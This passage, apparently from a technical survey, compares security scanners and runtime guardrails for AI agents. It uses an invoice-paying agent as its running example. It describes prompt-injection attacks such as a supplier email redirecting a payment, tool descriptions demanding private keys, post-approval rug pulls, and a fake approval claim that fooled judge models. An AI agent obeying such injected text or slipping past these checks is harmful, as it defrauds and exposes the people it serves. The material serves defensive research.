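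These percentages measure agreement with automated verdicts, not detection rates. A language model, GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases, produced the verdicts after seeing the three scanners' results and information about the publisher and the skill's history. If the model relied on VirusTotal for malware and SkillSpector for everything else, the table would show this reversal even where both scanners were wrong. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend studying where the scanners disagree instead of how often they match the verdict. Several of them work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation.

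The registry's model also used evidence that no scanner covers. For example, it classified one browser-automation skill as malicious because its author openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Such a skill may not endanger the person who installs it, but a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute it.

### Tests against independent labels

Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected ClawHub's listings in June 2026 for *After the Party*. They found that its three scanners (VirusTotal, a static analyser and a language-model scanner) disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Measuring how often scanners are right requires labels that don't come from a scanner, so two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results. These reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which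 is a broader test than whether the skill was malicious.

| Scanner | Concerning skills flagged | Acceptable skills flagged | Flags the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analyser | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Reviewers had concerns about an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so combining the scanners did not catch everything that concerned them. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, because Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose current version exactly matched an archived copy from March. These rates may not hold for newer skills or ones that change often.

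In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used skills that other researchers had already labelled, gathering 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless ones from public collections and removing duplicates. They trained simple classifiers on the words in the skills' main instructions and tested them on collections not used in training. The best classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 9.4% when the training and test skills came from the same collections. Like the input filters in Fomin's study, the classifiers had learned the style of their sources. Most of the harmless skills in this test (455 of 545) came from a single collection, so the rate of false alarms could be quite different on other collections.

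Two ready-made scanners had the opposite problem in the same test, missing almost all the malicious skills. Cisco's skill scanner flagged 1.1% of the harmless skills and caught 2.5% of the malicious ones, while SkillSpector flagged 0.6% of the harmless skills and caught no malicious ones. SkillFortify, an academic scanner, caught 25.3% of the malicious skills but flagged harmless skills at about twice that rate, 49.9%.

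*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 31 real MCP servers. The researchers made malicious changes to the servers' code and recorded what happened when an agent used them. Cisco's MCP scanner then checked the list of tools and descriptions that each server had supplied. It flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions. On these figures, a flag did not help predict whether an attack would happen.

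The comparison slightly understates the scanner's accuracy, because the other sessions included some in which the server carried a malicious change that never took effect. The study counted a flag on one of those as a false positive, even though someone had tampered with the server. The low detection rate is harder to excuse. King and colleagues attribute it to running the scanner offline with only pattern rules, and to those rules looking for particular phrases from published attacks. The rules missed descriptions that made the same demand in new words, such as one telling the agent that "compliance" required it to read a private key first. A language-model reviewer might have caught some of these.

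The second reason is that 52 of the 82 malicious versions changed only what the server did and left its list of tools unchanged, so no scanner that reads only tool descriptions could detect them. For example, a server might copy every request to a hidden log while its descriptions were otherwise accurate. A scanner with access to the server's code could look for this.

### Why the figures differ between studies

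Cisco's skill scanner performed very differently in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Test of Cisco's skill scanner | Files given to the scanner | What counted as an alarm | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Main instructions only | A finding rated high or critical | 2.5% | 1.1% |
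| Truong-Le and colleagues, default settings | Whole skill | Any finding | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, with a language model | Whole skill | The scanner's own "unsafe" verdict | 85% | 67% |

Part of the gap comes from which files the scanners received. Wang and colleagues gave every scanner the same main instruction text, which made the comparison even but kept any malicious scripts out of view. A scanner checking invoice-match this way would have to judge the skill by what its author says it does. They also ran SkillSpector with its language model switched off, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how the full product performs.

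The alarm threshold accounts for another part. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single finding of any severity as an alarm, because that rule had worked best on a separate set of skills. Many ordinary skills download a package or read a password, so the rule flags many of them. Adding a language model did not help, but the team used Qwen3-8B, a small model that it ran locally. A stronger model might have done better.

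Studies also differ on what a scanner should find. A skill can be malicious, carelessly written by an honest author, or honest and well written but very powerful. SkillSpector's warnings often concern the third kind, so most of them count as false positives if the scanner is tested only on finding malice. The reviewers in *After the Party* accepted any concern that deserved a second look, which makes a flag easier to justify.

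Finally, scanners catch some kinds of harm better than others, so their average performance depends on the mix of attacks tested. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested scanners on pairs of skills, one carrying an attack and the other harmless. Cisco's scanner stopped every attack that stole data, but it let through half of those that made destructive changes and all of those that suppressed safeguards. SkillSpector let through only one of the attacks that suppressed safeguards, but it also held back 47% to 88% of the harmless skills in each of four categories of harm.

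As with input filters, it is more useful for a buyer to run the scanner, with its intended settings, on components it already has and trusts than to choose the study with the best design, which wouldn't settle the question.

### Scanners that check their own findings

Two designs from autumn 2026 are meant to keep the high detection rate of a scanner that flags patterns readily, without its false alarms. Both treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to investigate and reach a verdict only at a later stage.

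The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues first collects candidates from pattern rules, data tracing and a language model's reading of the instructions. A language model then receives each candidate with the relevant excerpts and has to answer three questions:

- Does the skill really do this, or is the passage a quoted example, a test file or a warning against doing it?
- Can text from someone other than the user, such as a web page or a comment, determine what the agent does?
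- Would the result go beyond what the user authorised?

The model must support each answer with a quotation from the skill's files. Ordinary software discards any quotation that doesn't match the files, so the model cannot confirm a finding with made-up evidence. The scanner reports a candidate only if all three answers are yes.

This second stage cut the false positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, while detection stayed at 96.0%. On a separate sample of 1,000 skills, half of them malicious, the scanner caught 91.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. The order of the stages seems to matter. Another academic scanner, SkillSieve, uses lightweight static checks to decide which skills to send to a language model. On one benchmark, it flagged even fewer harmless skills (0.6%) but caught only 55.4% of the malicious ones, because the static checks cleared most of the malicious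 skills it missed before they reached the model.

Gandhi and colleagues also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner reported 59 findings. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them and rated 41 as low severity, 11 as medium and one as high. The confirmed findings were mistakes by the skills' authors, such as letting a skill run commands it found in outside text, and none of the affected skills was malicious.

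The scanner's miss rate is harder to estimate. The analysts read 52 of the skills in full and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had reported. But those skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something, so the true rate could be higher.

Truong-Le and colleagues add sandboxed execution. An agent tries out each skill in an isolated container for up to five minutes, using dummy data. It skips dangerous steps, such as sending real passwords, and records that the skill asked for them. A group of language models then weighs the static findings and the sandbox record against the skill's stated purpose. To see what each kind of evidence contributed, the team ran the same models with different inputs:

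| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Contents, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

Static findings alone made the models label too few skills as malicious. The sandbox record accounted for most of the improvement. It raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.70 to 0.85, and both kinds of evidence together raised it to 0.89. With its language model on, Cisco's scanner also caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 harmless ones instead of five. The new system used a much larger language model than Cisco's did in this test, so its design may not explain all of the difference. The team ran each skill in the sandbox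 only once and did not test skills written to evade the system.

These results are a clear advance, but a busy registry would still get many false alarms. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, as in ClawHub's automated verdicts, 10,000 skills would include 30 malicious ones. At the rates Truong-Le and colleagues measured, their full system would catch about 26 of them and flag about 830 harmless skills. Gandhi and colleagues measured a 91.0% detection rate and a 1.2% false-positive rate. At those rates, their scanner would catch about 27 and flag about 120 harmless skills, so roughly one alarm in five would be real. Reviewers could work through those 150 or so alarms, but Cisco's default settings would give them about 5,500.

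### The skill that reads its own key

A second look is necessary because scanners commonly raise false alarms about skills that use API keys. An API key is a secret key that many online services require the customer's software to send with every request. Developers usually keep the key in an environment variable, a named setting on the computer, so that it does not appear in the code. A skill that uses such a service has to read the key and send it over the internet, which a scanner can mistake for theft because a skill that steals keys does the same two things.

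The company K-Dense publishes a free library of 163 skills for scientific work and scans it for security problems every week. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its staff, describes the results. The August 2026 scan produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Of those 34, 28 came from three rules that fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and contacts the network. The staff checked the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan in July and concluded that all were false positives. They identified skills that read their own keys as a systematic cause.

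K-Dense was judging its own product in that review, and it published the August findings before it had reviewed them. Not every warning about stolen data was wrong, either. The staff found and fixed one real problem under a related rule, and a company that silenced all such rules to save time would have missed it.

The same library caused a false alarm in the newer system that uses a sandbox. The library's "research-lookup" skill reads an OpenRouter key and sends it to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models. The skill's documentation also tells users to install a vendor's program by downloading a script and running it immediately. Nothing malicious happened in the sandbox, and the skill's score of 27.5 was below the threshold of 35. The system's language models still rated the skill 92 out of 100 for malice. They described the installation command as harmless in one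 part of their report and as remote code execution in another.

The legitimate skill differs from a malicious one in where it sends the key. Sending an OpenRouter key to OpenRouter is normal, and sending it anywhere else is probably theft. A scanner can check this only if it has data on which company issued the key and which addresses belong to that company. The installation command is harder to judge. It may be the vendor's official method, but whoever controls the script's web address can change the script at any time, so it was reasonable to flag the command even though the scanner's verdict was wrong.

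### When a component changes after approval

A scan describes one version of a component at one point in time. Public registries change quickly. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, and that 41% of them had more than one version. If the company approves invoice-match in March and its author adds the line that sends away the vendor records in May, the March scan is still accurate for the March version but does not help a company whose agent updates its skills automatically.

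Security researchers call the deliberate form of this a rug pull. The author publishes a harmless tool, waits until people have approved it and then changes it. The problem predates AI agents. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant found that developers could change a skill's software after Amazon approved the skill.

Companies can respond by pinning each skill to the version they approved. When they approve a skill, they record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. The harness blocks any copy with a different fingerprint until someone has scanned and approved it. This works well for a skill whose files are all on the company's own computer.

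Scanning works less well when part of the component runs elsewhere. Many MCP servers run on the supplier's computers, where the customer cannot inspect the code. The customer can fingerprint the tool descriptions to detect a new tool or a rewritten description. But this would miss the 52 malicious versions that left the tool list unchanged, because their fingerprints would match the benign server's.

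A skill can also stay the same while the material it downloads changes. The one known problem that Gandhi's scanner missed in the 52 skills was of this kind. During installation, the skill's manager program fetched text from a registry, and the agent treated that text as standing instructions in later sessions. Someone could replace the text without changing any file that the scanner examined.

Scan results go out of date even when the component doesn't change, because scanners improve. K-Dense rescans changed skills every week. It also repeats the whole scan when the scanner or its language model has a new version, and at least every thirty days. Kassis and colleagues point out that users generally decide whether to trust a skill only once, when they install it.

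### When a clean component is too powerful

A scanner may correctly find that a component is free of malware and does what its author promises, but the component can still give an agent more power than the job needs. One of ClawHub's clean skills handles health data from a fitness tracker along with the owner's login tokens. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both the clean result and the score correct, because the skill does what its author promises and the score reflects the risk its user accepts.

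Most skills on ClawHub appear to have sensitive abilities. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of twelve such abilities, including running system commands, reading passwords and deleting files. They found signs of at least one in 85% of the skills, and signs of running system commands in 58%. The search matched text patterns, so some skills may mention an ability without using it. Rejecting every skill flagged this way would leave a company with only 15% of them to choose from.

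Two skills that each seem low-risk can also be dangerous together. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup skill that copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public website when the user needs technical help. Each has a sensible purpose, and a scan of either alone may find nothing serious. But an attacker who can inject text into the agent's input can expose the passwords and keys just by making the agent run the backup skill and then the debugging skill.

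Their scanner looks for such combinations by mapping which skills write files or produce text that other skills use. It caught 665 of the 668 dangerous sets in a benchmark of skill sets and flagged 9 of the 657 others. In the 1,587 skills from GitHub, it found two real dangerous combinations, one of which could send private conversation history to a Slack channel. But the scanner needs a list of the skills the company has installed, so a registry that checks each new skill separately cannot find these combinations for its users. K-Dense advises people to install only the skills a project needs, which also leaves fewer combinations to check.

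The invoice agent's accounting server could pass every scan described here and still offer a vendor-records tool that can edit bank details when it doesn't need to. An instruction hidden in one supplier's email could then lead the agent to replace another supplier's account number, even though the tool was working as its maker intended.

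## How do runtime guardrails decide whether an action may go ahead?

Suppose the invoice agent has read the stationery supplier's email asking for payment into a new account. The input filter passed the email, the scanners found nothing wrong with the payment tool, and the model has produced a call to pay £480 into that account. Before the harness runs the call, a runtime guardrail decides what happens to it. In tests from 2026, several guardrails cut the attack success rate to a few per cent, but some of them also blocked much of the agents' legitimate work.

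### One payment from proposal to record

To block a payment, a guardrail has to intercept an agent's call before the payment tool receives it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes checks before an action, which can prevent it, from checks on logs, which can only detect it afterwards. A company that rents an agent may have access only to the logs.

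Agents can write the same request in different ways, so some guardrails first convert it to a standard form. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail of the same name that does this. In one example, three versions of an email request have their fields in different orders, and one also has an extra space and an empty field. Faramesh converts all three to the same text, so they get the same fingerprint.

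The guardrail then takes the tool's name, the account number and the sum from the call, but it has to get other facts from places an attacker cannot write to. LeanGuard (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of the company's own database and keeps a log of the agent's earlier actions. It never treats text in a tool result as evidence, so a line in the email claiming that the finance director has approved the new account has no effect. If a rule requires someone's confirmation, the confirmation covers only the exact action that person saw, and the agent can use it only once.

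With these facts, the guardrail can allow the call, deny it, modify it or hold it until a person decides. The agent can often continue after a denial, especially if the denial message includes the reason. In a customer-service test, LeanGuard blocked 983 calls when its messages stated only that a call had not run. When the messages also named the broken rule and gave a hint, it blocked 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

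Modification is less developed. If an agent tries to spend 70 units when its budget has 40 left, LeanGuard's software can search for a similar call that the rules allow, such as spending 40. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument. It ran only on recorded denials, so no agent received a corrected call. A company would also have to decide which changes preserve the user's intention. Replacing the new account number with the one on file might be acceptable, but paying half the invoice probably isn't.

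Finally, the guardrail records its decision. In Fatmi's design, the record holds the request's fingerprint, the version of the rules, a fingerprint of the system's state, the decision and the time. It also links to the previous record, so later tampering would break the chain. The payment tool runs only if it receives a signed approval for that exact request, so an approval for the old account number would not work for the new one. The whole process took a median of 2.24 milliseconds on one workstation. Kaptein and colleagues warn that such records contain the sensitive data the guardrail is supposed to protect, so companies need to restrict who can read them.

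Records also help to prevent double payments. LeanGuard logs an approved payment before the tool runs, so the agent cannot try again if the bank's reply never arrives. In a test of Faramesh, 64 parallel processes sent the same request a million times without causing a duplicate action. However, this protects only against identical requests, so it would miss a second payment if the call included a new date from the supplier's reminder. The company would need a separate rule against paying the same invoice number twice.

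### Failing open and failing closed

A guardrail can crash, run out of time or lack the data it needs. It can then either fail open, letting calls through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them until it can run its checks again. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. But an outage then stops every agent that depends on the guardrail, so they also recommend backup systems and constant monitoring. In Fatmi's tests of timeouts and an emergency stop, Faramesh denied or postponed all 200 requests.

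Missing data can make a guardrail fail open without anyone noticing. Suppose a rule allows a payment unless the supplier's account number has changed in the past 30 days, and the change history is unavailable. A carelessly written guardrail would treat the missing history as no change and allow the payment. LeanGuard distinguishes "no change" from "could not check" and denies the call if any relevant check fails.

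A company can let some tools fail open and make others fail closed. A late stationery payment does little harm, so the payment tool should fail closed. The company might let the purchase-order lookup fail open, because it only reads records and the agent would still have to pass the payment check before sending money.

### Models that compare actions with the goal

Some guardrails use a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's request. Meta released an open-source example, LlamaFirewall, in April 2025. It includes Prompt Guard 2, the input filter covered earlier, and a tool that scans code written by agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), it also has an alignment check, which inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has hijacked its goal. The Cloud Security Alliance says this check is experimental and uses large Llama models.

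For the £480 payment, such a model would receive the employee's request to process the morning's invoice and the agent's reasoning about the new account. It might recognise a common fraud, or it might treat using the account number on an invoice as a normal part of paying it.

Models can also help write the checks. *guardscope* (2026) describes GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into code that checks the agent's actions, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and tests sequences of actions against them. This saves people from writing every rule by hand, but if the model misreads a policy, the check will repeat the mistake every time it runs.

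*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) measured the effect of letting a judge model block an agent's calls. In 949 AgentDojo runs without a guardrail, 4.7% of attacks succeeded. A 3-billion-parameter judge reduced that to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its users' tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected task success, but 3.2% of attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 4.7% could be due to chance.

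A second test suggests why the two judges behaved so differently. Ray gave them 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the wording of the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool result in the other. The 7-billion-parameter judge rated the tool-result version as riskier about 97% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so only 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing, so it may have stopped attacks mainly by blocking so many actions.

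Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a comparison of 389 tasks with and without the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, and five succeeded only with it. To predict a judge's effect, a company therefore has to rerun the agent with the judge in place rather than just score old logs.

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A fixed rule tests the tool's name and arguments and always gives the same answer for the same call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, provide a small language for such rules. For the invoice agent, a simplified version might be:

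```
forbid submit_payment when { not (amount <= 1000) },
       fallback: request user inspection

allow  submit_payment when { account == "20417733" and amount <= 1000 }
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first. The £480 payment is under the limit, so the first rule does not stop it. But the account number in the email differs from 20417733, the one in the company's vendor records, so the "allow" rule doesn't apply either. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, however convincing the email is. The fallback for a blocked call can end the task, refer the decision to the user or return an error message that lets the agent try something else.

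AgentSpec, another rule language, has a similar structure. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists AgentSpec's parts as triggers, predicates and enforcement actions. A trigger is the event that starts a check, such as a call to the payment tool. A predicate is the condition to test, and the enforcement action is what happens if the condition holds.

Progent can use a language model to write the first set of rules from the user's request, including values such as the account number and the limit, before the agent reads any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A separate program called a solver then checks mathematically whether the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed. If so, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

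The solver can check that a new rule is narrower than the old one, but not that it is the right rule. Suppose the first rules let the invoice agent pay any account, and the model reads the fraudulent email before the vendor record. The model could then restrict payments to the fraudster's account, and the solver would accept the change because it allows fewer payments. The company could prevent this with a permanent rule that payments may go only to accounts in its vendor records.

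In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Without any updates to its first set of rules, Progent reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool result could lead the model that updates the rules to relax them. The current version of Progent addresses this by requiring approval for any update that expands the agent's permissions. In their main test, however, Shi and colleagues approved all such updates automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show that the model usually wrote good rules, but do not measure how much a stricter approver would help. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed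 approval, so it would be feasible for a person to review them.

LeanGuard goes further and includes a mathematical proof about the guardrail itself. Its rules are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It has three kinds of rule, called permits, requirements and prohibitions, and combines them as follows:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition holds, and no check has failed

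Sankar and colleagues proved that the software always follows this definition, but not that the rules express what the company wants. A model drafted the rules from written policies and people corrected them by hand. If both missed a rule, the proof would not reveal the omission.

LeanGuard was tested on τ²-bench, which contains customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The airline and shop policies, for example, became rules about cancellations and customers' consent. Without LeanGuard, agents using five Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the rules prohibited. With it, they carried out none, and their success rate fell slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%.

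Results on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, show how much a guardrail's effects depend on its rules. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. But Sankar and colleagues had allowed the agents only to read data, so success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes to data, success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Read-only rules suit an agent that answers questions about invoices, but they would prevent the invoice agent from making payments.

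### Rules that follow the data

The example rule compares the account number with a known value. An information-flow guardrail also tracks where each value came from. It could label the number in the email "outside sender" and the number in the vendor record "company data", and let the payment tool use only the number labelled "company data". The scanner built by Gandhi and colleagues uses similar labels to examine code before installation, while the guardrail uses them to track real data as the agent works.

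CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses this approach. As Sankar and colleagues describe it, CaMeL separates the trusted flow of control from untrusted data and restricts where that data can go. Kim and colleagues group it with designs that plan tool calls in one component and process tool results in another, so text in a result cannot directly change the plan. In the invoice example, the planning component would use the employee's request to plan the steps of finding the invoice, comparing it with the order and paying the supplier. The supplier's email could provide an invoice number but not add a step that changes the vendor record.

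Labels tend to spread. If the agent combines an email and a vendor record into one summary, a cautious system has to label the whole summary as untrusted, along with anything the agent derives from it. Eventually the agent may have no trusted data left to work with. Kim and colleagues call this label creep and say that it can make an agent unusable unless it has safe rules for removing labels. Tracking can also slow an agent down considerably. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and none used information-flow control.

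An action can use data from a trusted source and still not be permitted. For example, a vendor record may contain the correct bank account for a supplier the employee never asked the agent to pay.

### Rules over a whole sequence

Suppose a company allows its agent to read a confidential contract and to email people outside the company. A rule applied to each call separately would allow both actions, but together they could reveal the contract to an outsider. The guardrail therefore has to take the earlier read into account when the agent proposes the email.

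Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that can do this as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes four inputs and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent's proposed next step would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path of steps the agent has already taken, with their inputs and outputs. s* is the proposed next step, and Σ is information shared across all the company's agents. The function must be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same probability.

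One example policy scores an outgoing message by taking the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and dividing it by the scale's maximum. If a contract has a sensitivity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, an email to someone outside the company scores 0 before the agent reads the contract and 0.8 afterwards. The company sets score thresholds that determine whether the guardrail lets the email through, pauses the task for a warning or a person's approval, or blocks the email and ends the task.

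Ordinary access control is a simple case of this function, because it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never email confidential data", does not fit the definition, because it makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one.

Guardrails need shared information when the steps belong to different agents. In a bank, one agent might advise on a confidential merger while another handles trading. Information about the merger can pass between them even if each agent follows its own rules. A guardrail with a shared record of what each agent has read could block the exchange.

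To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues multiply the chances that each is satisfied and subtract the result from 1:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65 (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so many minor concerns can add up to a block. The formula gives a true probability only if the violations are independent, and violations of overlapping policies about the same data would not be. Two of the paper's authors are building a commercial system whose scores currently indicate severity rather than true probability, because nobody has enough labelled records to calibrate them. The paper contains no experiments.

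The sensitivity policy also restricts harmless messages. After the agent has read the contract, an email about office opening hours gets the same score as one with the contract attached. A company could also check the message's content, but that check might miss a reworded passage.

Some sequence rules are impossible to enforce before an action. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the guardrail can't check whether the confirmation will come, and it can't take the money back afterwards. Blocking the payment might stop a sequence that would have followed the rule. A company could instead require confirmation of one payment before the agent makes the next, which the guardrail can check in the log.

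A learned model can also assess sequences of actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that gives a proposed action two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up over earlier steps. Such a model could catch a suspicious sequence that no rule prohibits, but its scores are harder to explain than a broken rule.

### AIRGuard and the price of stricter checks

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. It is based on the principle that an agent may use outside text as information, but only the user, a trusted policy or someone's explicit consent can authorise an action.

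AIRGuard first describes each tool call by its type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that most directly prompted it. It then compares this description with a record of what the agent may do, on which targets and for how long. Documents and tool results cannot add to this record. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the likely effects, for example by inspecting a script before the agent runs it. It can respond more strictly if the estimated risk is high, but it does not permit actions outside the agent's authority even if the estimated risk is low. Finally, it logs the step and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside address. AIRGuard can allow the action, block it, ask the user or run it in isolation.

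Qin and colleagues tested it on AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks through skills and other files and 50 harmless tasks. They compared it with two other defences. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions. MELON runs the task again with parts of the input masked and looks for suspicious similarities between the tool calls. The last column gives results for harmless tasks on DTAP-150, a selection of 150 tasks from DTap, across the same four models.

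| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless DTAP-150 tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 63.7% | 36.3% | 20.9% | 86–94% |
| ARGUS | 22.0% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 52–60% |
| MELON | 18.7% | 26.4% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 42–52% |
| AIRGuard | 8.8% | 9.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 72–78% |

On the two OpenAI models, AIRGuard let through 8.8% and 9.9% of attacks, compared with 18.7% to 26.4% for the other defences. On the two Claude models, ARGUS did as well as AIRGuard. On GPT-5.4-mini, AIRGuard reduced the number of successful attacks only from 12 with no defence to eight. More attacks succeeded on that model with ARGUS or MELON than with no defence, which could partly reflect variation between runs.

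With AIRGuard, agents completed 72% to 78% of the harmless tasks in DTAP-150, down from 86% to 94% without a defence. They completed far fewer with either of the other two defences. On AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced task completion by no more than four percentage points for any model.

In one AgentTrap case, a user asked an agent to update a presentation using a skill whose script would secretly insert a note. AIRGuard's record authorized reading, writing and responding, but not running scripts, so it blocked the script. This stopped the attack, but the agent also told the user that it could not complete the task. AIRGuard would have blocked a harmless script for the same reason.

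Of the 17 attacks that got past AIRGuard on the OpenAI models, 11 succeeded because it failed to recognise a decisive step as dangerous. Enforcing the policy outside the agent still worked much better than only putting it in the prompt. When Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the prompt alone cut attack success from 22% to 17%, while the full guardrail cut it to 4%. With the full guardrail, the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 86% to 75%.

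### Output checks against leaked secrets

The strongest-looking result for fixed checks comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), which tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Only the two with an output check in application code, outside the model, prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks.

The test was about extracting secrets from a model's instructions, and such secrets are unusually easy to specify. A program can search a reply for a known password, but no similar search will find a payment that the company did not want. The result was also close to guaranteed, because the output check blocked replies that contained text from the instructions, and the scoring counted a leak only if it found the exact secrets, the assistant's name or a long enough phrase from the same instructions. A password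 spelled backwards or in code could have passed the check without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company Swept AI, acknowledge that both the check and the scoring miss reworded and encoded secrets.

The study is good evidence for searching replies for known secrets and for its simpler advice to keep passwords out of prompts. It provides little evidence on whether fixed rules can prevent other kinds of harm.

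### Fixed enforcement or a model's judgement?

Researchers disagree about how much of the decision a model should make. Supporters of deterministic enforcement want ordinary software outside the agent's model to decide. Deep and colleagues argue that the model cannot enforce the defence because it is the component under attack. Kaptein and colleagues add that an auditor must be able to repeat a decision and get the same answer, because otherwise nobody could verify the log.

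A separate model used as a judge can also be deceived. Ray added a short claim to the judges' input saying that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, eight of 11 judges then missed significantly more violations, and their miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The claim would not have affected a rule that compares two account numbers.

The case for having a model judge actions is that many harms are hard to define in advance. In April 2025, *LlamaFirewall* (2025) introduced Meta's guardrail system and justified its real-time monitor partly by "the absence of deterministic solutions". Progent, which puts deterministic controls on tool calls, appeared the same month. Such controls have since become much more capable, but they still depend on facts that a program can check. Ray points out that software can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to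 each recipient, whereas a rule against emailing personal data needs a way to recognise personal data. This is usually a model, so the rule is misapplied when the model makes a mistake.

Fixed rules also leave gaps that no proof can reveal. Sankar and colleagues wrote rules only for the parts of the τ²-bench policies that a check on tool calls could enforce. A language model then reviewed the conversations against the full policies, flagging 9.7% of those run without LeanGuard and 6.5% of those run with it. Some flags reflected real gaps in the rules. Others were the reviewer's mistakes, including 18 cases in which it flagged switching on roaming although the company's data confirmed that the phone was abroad. Because LeanGuard checks only tool calls, it was also much less effective when the harm lay in what the agent told the user. Such attacks succeeded in 41.0% of customer-service and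 travel tests without it and in 30.2% with it.

Designs from the second half of 2026 increasingly combine model judgement with programmed rules. *Think Before You Act*, from October, combines a model's estimate of whether a call follows the policy with program checks of facts from the tools, and lets the agent revise the call. It also describes ToolFence, in which fixed rules control authorisation and a model judges which capabilities to grant.

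A guardrail's model can make mistakes, so the important design choice is what the model is allowed to change. In AIRGuard, a model's risk estimate can make the response stricter but cannot give the agent new authority, so the fixed limits still apply if an attacker deceives the model. Where a model can grant capabilities, an attacker may be able to obtain one just by deceiving it. The drawback of allowing the model only to make responses stricter is that its false alarms can block more legitimate work.

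For the £480 payment, fixed rules could compare the account number with the vendor record and the amount with the purchase order. A model could then hold the payment if the goods on the invoice look unlike anything the company ordered. It should not be able to approve an account that the rules have rejected.

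## What do the controls miss, even when combined?

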